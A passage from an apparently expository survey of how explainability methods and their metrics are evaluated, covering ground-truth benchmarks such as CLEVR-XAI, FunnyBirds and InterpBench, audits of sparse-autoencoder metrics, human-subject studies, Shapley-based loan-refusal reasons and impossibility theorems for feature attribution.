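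With each method at its best removal level, DictXAI came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of a network trained on clean images for all three kinds of watermark. Schnake and colleagues also stress that it needed to remove only 1.0% to 5.8% of its dictionary elements, compared with 5.7% to 9.6% of pixels for LRP. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a dictionary element can cover many pixels, so the accuracies are more informative. The horizontal axis of the union test has the same problem. The test doesn't cover DRSA, because it excludes methods whose concepts exist only inside the network and cannot be subtracted from an image.

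## Tests in which the right answer is known

Schnake and colleagues could test for a watermark because they had added it themselves. Other researchers build whole datasets or networks so that they know which explanation is correct. They then score each method by how closely its explanations match the correct one.

### Scenes with a question

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built such a test from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The test has five steps:

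1. Generate a scene from a list that records every object's position, size, shape, colour and material.
2. Generate a question as a short program. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program finds the only tiny cyan sphere and looks up its material.
3. Run the program on the list. It returns the correct answer, and the pixels of the object it selects form the mask.
4. Give the scene and the question to a network trained on other CLEVR questions, and compute a heatmap if it answers correctly.
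5. Compare the heatmap with the mask.

Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy uses only how the pixels rank by value. If the mask has 100 pixels and 60 of the heatmap's 100 highest-valued pixels lie inside it, rank accuracy is 0.6. Unlike IoU, neither score requires the heatmap to cover the object exactly.

The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 questions about a single object correctly. The last column of the table counts the heatmap's mass on any object in the scene, relevant or not.

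| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Guided backpropagation scores higher here than the gradient and Grad-CAM, although it failed the parameter randomisation test and they passed. Its resemblance to an edge detector cannot fully explain this. On a plain background, an edge detector would also mark mostly objects, but the same ones whatever the question. About four fifths of the mass that guided backpropagation placed on objects was on the right one (0.58 of 0.72). Grad-CAM did poorly partly because it enlarges a coarse map from a late layer. For objects of more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy was 0.55.

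Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method using the same questions they scored it on, which favours methods with many settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with black. Tuning it this way is possible only when the right answer is known.

The benchmark also has 100,000 complex questions, many of which involve several objects. The designers could not settle on one correct mask for these questions. Their narrowest mask contains only the objects that the question singles out, while the widest question-specific mask contains every object that the program selects at any step. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the narrow mask and 0.91 with the wide one.

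### What the network actually uses

The masks mark what the network should use, but a trained network may have learned to use something else, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it could recognise a sphere by its shadow, which lies outside the mask. A faithful heatmap would then mark the shadow and score lower for doing so.

Arras and colleagues assumed that the network mainly looks at the target object, and they checked this with questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. If the network often relied on shadows for other questions, the heatmaps should be clearly more accurate on colour questions. Accuracy hardly changed for the best methods (LRP rose from 0.85 to 0.87), so they concluded that the assumption held. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from the heatmaps being tested.

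A more direct remedy is to first test how the network responds to changes in the input. Researchers could recolour the target object and check that the network's answer changes, then recolour the other objects and remove the shadows and check that the answer stays the same. They would score heatmaps only on questions that pass both checks. Such changes are easy to make in rendered scenes, because the computer can redraw the scene without leaving a hole in the image.

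### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) based their *FunnyBirds* benchmark on interventions, such as removing a bird's beak by rendering the same scene without it. They designed several beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails, which can form 2,592 birds, and chose 50 of these combinations as the classes. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

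Half of the training images show birds with random parts removed. If the remaining parts fit several classes, the network learns to treat all of those classes as correct. A bird without a beak is therefore a familiar input. This avoids the main weakness of removal tests on photographs, which is that they produce images unlike those the network was trained on.

Hesse and colleagues score a heatmap by adding up its values within each part and counting a part as marked if its sum exceeds a certain share of the total. Completeness combines four measures.

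| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Sufficient parts | How much of a set of parts that identifies the class is marked |
| Preservation | How often the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain |
| Deletion | How often the prediction changes when the marked parts disappear |
| Distractibility | The share of unimportant parts and background objects left unmarked |

An object or part counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%. Completeness is the average of two numbers, the distractibility score and the mean of the other three scores, so a heatmap that marks everything scores only about 0.5.

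Correctness compares the heatmap's values with the effect of removing each part alone:

correctness = 1/2 + 1/2 · (average rank correlation)

A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. If a heatmap swaps the most important of the five parts with the third most important, the rank correlation is 0.6 and the score is 0.8.

Contrastivity tests whether the heatmap changes with the class being explained. Hesse and colleagues pick two other classes that each share two parts with the bird in the image, with no overlap between the two pairs. The heatmap for each class should give more weight to the pair that class shares with the bird. Before testing the explanation, they confirm that the network uses the expected parts by keeping only images where, for each class, removing its own pair lowers its score more than removing the other pair does. Guessing scores 0.5.

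The measure of sufficient parts excludes misclassified images, but a correct prediction does not show which of several sufficient sets of parts the network used. A heatmap could therefore get a perfect score for highlighting a set that the network did not use.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and methods. The table shows a selection, including RISE, which estimates importance by covering random parts of the image. The BagNet network classifies small image patches separately and adds up the results, so it produces its own heatmap.

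| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
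| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| BagNet | Its own heatmap | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

BagNet had the best average. Correctness was the lowest of the three scores in eight of the ten rows. Grad-CAM's correctness score of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.10. The ranking of the methods depended on the network.

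An accurate heatmap can get a low correctness score, because the score treats the effects of single removals as the truth. In the four-patch model, the Shapley heatmap is just as accurate as these effects, but its rank correlation with them is 0.33, which would give it a correctness of only 0.67. Parts are likely to be redundant in FunnyBirds too, since a few are often enough to tell the 50 classes apart. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes each part individually.

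In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test a method that builds a heatmap from separate concepts, such as "yellow beak". On ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity, and beat five competitors on all three. The comparison did not include integrated gradients, which in the original study had higher completeness (0.86) and contrastivity (0.98) on ResNet-50 but lower correctness (0.59). Scores from the two studies are only roughly comparable, since Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.78 in one and 0.68 in the other. ConEx also had an advantage because its concepts were the five bird parts, which are the units that the benchmark scores.

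### Beyond colour images

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to other kinds of data. They call such benchmarks SAIG, for synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth. They distinguish the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model, and use only the latter as the ground truth, so a heatmap can be correct even when the model is inaccurate. They define the importance of a part as its single-removal effect.

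They used three kinds of data:

- **Silhouettes.** They turned the FunnyBirds images into black and white shapes and dropped three classes that differed from others only in colour.
- **Time series.** They followed each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of every point from the centre. Removing a wing from the picture changes the corresponding stretch of the series.
- **Tables.** Each example has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of their sines exceeds 0.6. To intervene, they lower one feature by one step.

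The study compared nine methods using three metrics. SIM measures the overlap of the two sets of importances after scaling, so a perfect match scores 1. AUC measures how well the explanation separates relevant positions from random ones, and guessing scores 0.5. KL divergence measures how far the two distributions differ.

| Method | Silhouettes: SIM | Silhouettes: AUC | Time series: SIM | Tables: SIM |
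|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP (window) | – | – | 0.42 | – |
| T-SHAP (region) | – | – | 0.39 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | 0.78 |

On silhouettes, LIME came last on SIM but first on AUC and KL divergence. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered inputs. Like KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, it first divided the image into regions, which helped it separate the bird from the background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME still divided the credit poorly among the bird's parts. SIM scores also varied widely between images. For the three methods at the top of the table, the standard deviation was about 0.43, close to the maximum possible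 with their average, so most images must have scored near 0 or 1.

The gradient probably scored near-perfectly on tables because of how the truth was defined. Lowering a feature from 0.80 to 0.79 and recording the change in output is almost the same calculation as a gradient. Integrated gradients compared each feature with a baseline of 0, which is a different quantity, so its lower score does not mean that it described the model badly. Interventions show what a model responds to, but researchers must choose the size of the change, and this choice favours some methods.

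### Networks with a known algorithm

To test explanations of a network's internal mechanisms, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they already know. Such an explanation is often a circuit, meaning the components that together carry out a task. Tracr translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the circuit in advance.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a Tracr transformer are zero and that each feature has its own direction, whereas ordinary networks are thought to pack many features into fewer directions. A method could succeed on a Tracr transformer because the unused components are easy to spot.

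Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic transformers to contain the same circuits. They relied on interchange interventions, in which a model processes one input while one of its components receives the activation it would have for another input. Suppose a program counts the letter "a" in a text and answers "yes" if there are more than two. The text "abab" gives "no". If the counting component receives its activation for "aaaa", the answer should change to "yes". Training combines three demands:

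1. The new transformer must give correct answers without interventions.
2. When the researchers swap an activation in the Tracr model and in the matching component of the new transformer, the two outputs must agree.
3. When they swap an activation outside the circuit, the new transformer's answer must not change.

The last demand was new. Without it, components outside the circuit often did part of the computation, so the supposed circuit was not the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues kept training until the networks met the second and third demands in every test on separate validation data. The remedy of intervening on the model is thus part of how the model is built. The guarantee covers only inputs like those used in training, and components outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output.

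The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 transformers, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for identifying the person a sentence's indirect object refers to. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the Tracr-based models to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which prunes connections that have little effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing applied to whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison without known circuits had left it unclear which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that uses integrated gradients came close to ACDC.

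Each InterpBench model performs a single task and has too few features to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To test SAEs, researchers instead generate artificial activations that contain known features.

### Do the rankings carry over to natural data?

The artificial benchmarks sometimes rank the same method differently. Grad-CAM ranked last on mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI but had the best average on VGG16 in FunnyBirds. One likely reason is that the FunnyBirds correctness metric compares only the totals for different parts, so it penalizes a blurred heatmap less for spilling onto the background.

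Few studies directly check whether results on synthetic images hold for real ones. Hesse and colleagues write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", because several agree with earlier work. For example, both FunnyBirds and an earlier study with people found that ProtoPNet, a network that explains its predictions by pointing to similar training patches, often matches patches that do not look alike to people. Using real backgrounds and textured parts also hardly affected their analysis. They did not compare their full ranking of methods with one from photographs.

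Elisha and colleagues tested the same six methods on FunnyBirds and, with insertion and deletion, on ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 each time. Insertion and deletion gave the same ranking. The rank correlation between that ranking and the FunnyBirds results is 1 for contrastivity and 0.83 for both completeness and correctness. This agreement is encouraging, but six methods are few, and the five competing methods were included because they had done well on photographs.

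Integrated gradients, which they left out of the FunnyBirds test, beat both Grad-CAM and RISE on all three scores in Hesse and colleagues' FunnyBirds results for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it did worse than both methods on insertion but better on deletion. Whether its FunnyBirds ranking carries over to photographs therefore depends on which of these two ImageNet tests one trusts.

For circuits, Gupta and colleagues checked whether their InterpBench models behave like ordinarily trained ones. For each of 11 randomly chosen tasks, they compared three transformers, one from Tracr, one from InterpBench and one with ordinary training, and measured each one's accuracy after removing the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds. The InterpBench model's accuracy consistently followed the ordinary model's more closely than the Tracr model's did. This supports using InterpBench instead of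 raw Tracr networks, but the ordinary models were also small and trained on artificial tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether ACDC's lead would hold for a language model trained on natural text.

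## Whether the metrics themselves can be trusted

A metric can be inconsistent or inaccurate. It should give nearly the same score when applied twice to the same explanation, and it should score good explanations higher than ones researchers have deliberately corrupted. In tests where researchers have built in a known correct explanation, scores should rise as explanations get closer to it.

A metric can be consistent without measuring anything of interest. For example, counting the red pixels in a heatmap would give the same score every time. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applies a distinction from psychological testing: a metric must be reliable (consistent) to be valid (measure what it is meant to measure), but reliability does not guarantee validity.

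### Early tests of faithfulness metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, introduced this approach to heatmaps. Psychologists cannot check a questionnaire against a person's true level of anxiety, so they check whether different raters and different questionnaires agree. Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater that ranks the heatmap methods and measured the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

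α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

If the rankings disagree by 0.4 on some scale and random rankings would disagree by 0.5, α is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random rankings would. The study also checked whether two metrics gave similar scores to the same heatmaps.

Tomsett and colleagues tested two metrics on four heatmap methods and an edge detector, using one network that classified 86% of the small CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One metric removed pixels cumulatively, as in a deletion test. The other changed one pixel at a time and correlated the fall in the class score with the pixel's value in the heatmap. They found that scores could vary widely between images and depended on details such as the colour used to replace pixels, and concluded that the two metrics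 did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

A low α does not always mean that the metric is flawed, because one method may be better on some images and another on others. In that case, an average over many images can still help to choose a method, but it is little help in judging whether a particular heatmap is right, which a doctor looking at one scan needs to know.

### Small and large disturbances

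Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed a more systematic test called MetaQuantus. It rests on the idea that a metric's scores should survive a trivial change and react to a drastic one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the explanations for a set of images.
2. Add noise to the images or to the network's weights. A change is small if the predicted class stays the same, and large if it does not. For pixels, suggested values are noise between −0.001 and 0.001 for a small change and between 0 and 1 for a large one.
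3. Compute new explanations and score them, and repeat this several times.
4. Compare the scores from before and after with a statistical test, and compare the rankings.

The test gives four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each expected behavior. After a small change, the metric's scores should have the same distribution and the explanation methods should keep their ranks. After a large change, the distribution should differ and the scores should be worse. The metric's overall result is the average of the four numbers.

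None of the ten metrics scored close to 1 on ImageNet. The table shows the scores of two faithfulness metrics, averaged over noise in the images and in the weights. Pixel-flipping is a removal test. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drops in the class score with the sums of the heatmap's values over those pixels. The last row gives the calculated score for a metric that returns random numbers.

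| Metric | Small change: same distribution | Small change: same ranks | Large change: different distribution | Large change: worse scores | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Pixel-flipping had the highest overall result of the ten metrics. Faithfulness correlation did hardly better than random numbers would, although its overall result of 0.48 could be mistaken for a middling one. The first column is also hard to interpret because it is an average p-value. P-values average 0.5 when two sets of scores differ only by chance, so an acceptable metric may never get near 1.

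The requirement that scores worsen after a large change is debatable for faithfulness metrics. If noise in the weights makes a bicycle classifier respond to the road instead, a heatmap that marks the road accurately explains the damaged network and should score well. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that their framework tests consistency and that nobody can establish validity without knowing the correct explanation.

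### An audit of SAE benchmarks

The most thorough recent test of this kind is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). It examined the quality metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Chanin had helped to write. The metrics include TPP, SCR, RAVEL, automatic scoring of latent descriptions by language models, and sparse probing, which trains a classifier to recognise a concept from only k latents and reports its accuracy. A newer version of sparse probing, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each classifier more carefully.

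Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE, a public one with about 65,000 latents for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs was noise in the metric. In the table, "top-50" means the test removes the 50 most relevant latents. The relative noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column shows the smallest difference between two SAEs' scores, with one run each, that is significant at the 5% level.

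| Metric | Mean | Relative noise | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automatic description score | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 0.039 |
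| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.086 |

A gap between SAE scores of 0.09 and 0.15 on TPP top-50 would look large but would not be reliable. The 23% is high partly because the score is close to zero. The percentage also depends on the SAE. On the same metric, Chanin found 18% for a smaller SAE on the same model, 7% for an SAE on GPT-2 Small and 6% for one on Llama 3.1.

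The threshold comes from the formula

smallest reliable difference = t · s · √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of runs per SAE, and t is 2.78 when s comes from five runs. With one run each, this gives 3.93 · s. Averaging three runs lowers it to about 2.3 · s, although the paper gives 1.6, which is the result for a standard deviation known exactly.

#### Scores that fall during training

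Chanin then trained four SAEs of clearly different designs on 1.5 billion tokens of text and evaluated them at 28 points during training. The SAEs reproduced the model's activations increasingly well, and sparse probing, sae-probes and the automatic description score all rose. But TPP and SCR fell when measured with 500 latents removed (top-500). TPP top-500 dropped by between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens, so anyone who relied on it would have preferred SAEs with less training. With only ten latents removed, TPP improved during training, while SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

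A falling score could be correct, because training might improve an SAE's reconstructions while making its latents less selective. To tell whether the metric is bad or the decline is real, researchers need SAEs whose quality they can calculate independently of the metric.

#### Metrics that could not separate similar SAEs

SAE developers usually compare small changes to one design. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the same SAE, each with three random seeds, and calculated how much of the variation in each metric came from the variant and how much from the seed or the point in training.

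The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only 7 of the 34 metrics. Pure noise would exceed that share less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven are basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents in use. The others are sae-probes with one or five latents and RAVEL's overall score. On SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Random scores would produce this result about 38% of the time, so it illustrates the problem but adds little evidence for it.

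The 27 other metrics are not necessarily wrong, because the variants may have been equally good in the respects these metrics measure, and three seeds are too few for precise estimates. Even the consistent metrics conflicted, and more runs would not change that. One variant had the best reconstruction error in all three seeds, while another had the best sae-probes result with five latents in all three.

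#### Planted features

For the third part of the audit, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which he had developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It generates artificial activations as sums of 16,384 planted features, each with its own direction. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "poodle" could be active only if "dog" is. The rest are independent of the trees. Some features occur far more often than others.

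Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs and seven levels of sparsity. He measured their true quality by pairing latents with planted directions and averaging the cosine similarities. Since the SAEs were too small to learn every feature, he assumed they had learned roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones and used the others as a control. A metric should correlate with true quality on the first group but not on the control.

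| Metric | 10 latents removed | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, features within reach | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, features within reach | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP was unrelated to true quality at its usual setting of ten latents, and at every setting it correlated better with quality on the features it should not have been able to measure. SCR tracked quality reasonably well with ten latents, but with 500, better SAEs scored worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the planted features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR even with ten latents removed. These results make it much less likely that the falling scores during training reflected a real decline in quality.

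Sparse probing did better. For concepts that combined several features within reach, its correlation with true quality rose from 0.48 with one latent to 0.87 with sixteen. On single features, however, it could not distinguish better SAEs from worse ones, because accuracy with sixteen latents was above 0.99 for almost all of them, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

#### The best metric and its blind spot

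Chanin concludes that sae-probes is the most reliable metric in the collection and recommends against using TPP and SCR at all. He attributes the stability of sae-probes mainly to its larger number of datasets and more careful tuning.

Another of Chanin's checks shows why sae-probes should not be the only metric. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates the latents, and a decoder, which turns them back into activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automatic description score at 0.790, because neither test uses the decoder. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR fell to about zero. An SAE that detects concepts but is useless for steering could therefore do very well on sae-probes. RAVEL's overall score was both stable and sensitive to this damage, but Chanin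 could not test it on planted features because RAVEL needs a real language model.

The audit's training experiments also used only one language model, and its planted features follow only one set of assumptions about how activations work. When Chanin varied those assumptions, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each variation included only five trained SAEs.

### Whether scores predict what people can do

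Another reason to trust a metric would be that it predicts how much an explanation helps people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed people image classifiers' decisions alongside heatmaps, then tested how well those people could predict the classifiers' outputs. The benefit varied widely between tasks, and the usual automatic scores poorly predicted which method would help.

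Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, asked people to judge whether a classifier's label was correct. Heatmaps helped no more than similar training images did, and when the images were of dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The heatmaps' automatic scores correlated poorly with people's performance. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues found that explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and helped them too little to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

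These results undermine the claim that a higher deletion or insertion score means a method is more helpful. They do not refute faithfulness metrics, because an accurate explanation can be hard to use. Anyone claiming that a method is more helpful has to test it by measuring people's performance, not by asking their opinions. Fresz and colleagues warn that participants in user studies tend to overestimate how well they understand a model.

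### Two readings of disagreement

Two metrics may rank the same explanations differently because both measure the same property and at least one measures it badly. If so, more data, more seeds and more realistic ways to remove features would help. The metrics may instead measure different properties, in which case measuring more precisely won't make them agree.

Shanklin and colleagues defend the second reading for faithfulness. They describe a metric by three choices: which comparisons it makes between the original input and altered ones, how it assesses the model's response in each comparison, and how it combines these assessments into one score. They express eight existing metrics in this form, including the following.

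| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the fall the heatmap predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Observed fall paired with the heatmap's total for the set | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | How far the score falls | Single comparison |
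| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | How much of the score remains | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in steps | How high the score is | Average |

Each row tests a different claim. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, which requires a definite claim, but a heatmap does not specify one. The list (1, 1, 1, 0) can be read as a prediction of how far the score will fall, a ranking of patches, or a selection of the three that matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore regard faithfulness as an incomplete requirement that people must fill in according to how the explanation will be used.

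Their argument is persuasive for the metrics in the table, but the framework includes only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs for different inputs, which excludes retraining tests such as ROAR. This restriction also helps produce the conclusion, because metrics that all score an explanation by the model's outputs will appear to share one standard of accuracy and differ only in how they apply it.

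Metrics sometimes disagree because of noise and sometimes because they measure different things, and repeated measurement can help to tell which. If a metric's rankings vary between seeds about as much as they differ from another metric's, noise is enough to explain the disagreement, as it was for TPP and SCR at their usual settings on Chanin's similar SAEs. If each metric repeats its ranking and the rankings still differ, as with reconstruction error and sae-probes, the metrics probably measure different things. A stable metric can also be consistently wrong, so repeatable rankings do not establish that it measures something sensible.

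#### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to a case where the choice has legal consequences. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rules do not require a particular method for choosing the reasons.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models too complex to interpret directly. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and divides the difference in the model's output among the factors using Shapley values. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

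Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the model's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, independently of the rest.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
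| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications, but correcting either of the other two factors would lower the log-odds more than correcting either of those listed. If the lender's records overstated the applicant's use of credit, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check those records.

These notices are partly meant to help applicants find errors and improve their chances, which favours ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. But that rule fails if the model imposes a penalty whenever either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors get zero, as with patches A and B in the four-patch model. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values must justify using shares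 of the total to choose which reasons the applicant sees.

A reference profile near the approval threshold suits the explanation of a loan refusal better than the researchers' illustrative reference, a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and an example in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. The procedure allows either reference.

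### A limit on what some heatmaps can reveal

An applicant may also ask whether a small increase in income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that an important class of heatmap methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, and two properties define it:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
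- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Together, these properties fix the score of feature j in such a sum:

score = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The formula uses the function's value at xⱼ but not its slope there. Suppose there is one feature, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. One model is f(x) = 2x. Another rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls by 4 per unit, so it also equals 2 at x = 1. Both get a score of 2, but a small increase in x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

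Someone who sees only the score must answer the same way for both models. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person guessed by tossing a coin. In the general theorem, the two probabilities become the test's sensitivity and specificity, each calculated for the worst possible model.

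The theorem needs two assumptions. First, for a question about changes of up to δ, the feature must be able to take every value in some interval that extends beyond xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. The baseline must also have a positive probability of falling inside this interval but outside the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to continue the behaviour near x in many different ways, using functions made of straight segments. Bilodeau and colleagues show that ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, while linear models do not.

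The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and only questions about a model's behaviour near one input. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate it when they summarise it as proof that no heatmap method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The plain gradient is exempt for very small changes. In the example, the gradients are 2 and −4, which distinguish the two models. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a Shapley value may still point in the right direction for a particular network. However, Bilodeau and colleagues found that such methods also failed in experiments on eight standard datasets. *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups instead of single features.

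The theorem matters for evaluation because researchers often treat completeness as a mark of quality. In one study of clinical trials, for example, researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion does not follow in general, and a metric that checks whether the scores add up would not reveal the mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the practical question first and then testing the model directly. For the loan applicant, this means running the model with several slightly higher incomes and recording its output. The approach works well for one feature, but the number of runs grows quickly for combinations of features.

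## How to compare an explanation method with its competitors

Even with a reliable metric, a new method can look better than it is if its competitors are weak or are tested under worse conditions. Researchers therefore have to choose the competitors and set the test conditions before they see any scores.

### Controls that should lose

A comparison needs at least one control, a competitor that a good method should easily beat. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built controls for SAEs by keeping the encoder or decoder weights at or near their random starting values. They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens of text, mainly with activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

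The headline figures look bad for SAEs, though they come from different controls. The controls scored 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). The table shows averages over three seeds for one SAE design, BatchTopK.

| SAE | What can learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
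|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder and, within limits, the decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | Activation thresholds and the decoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No control matched the trained SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder came close on probing but was far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the opposite. Picking the best control separately for each metric makes the controls look stronger than any one of them is.

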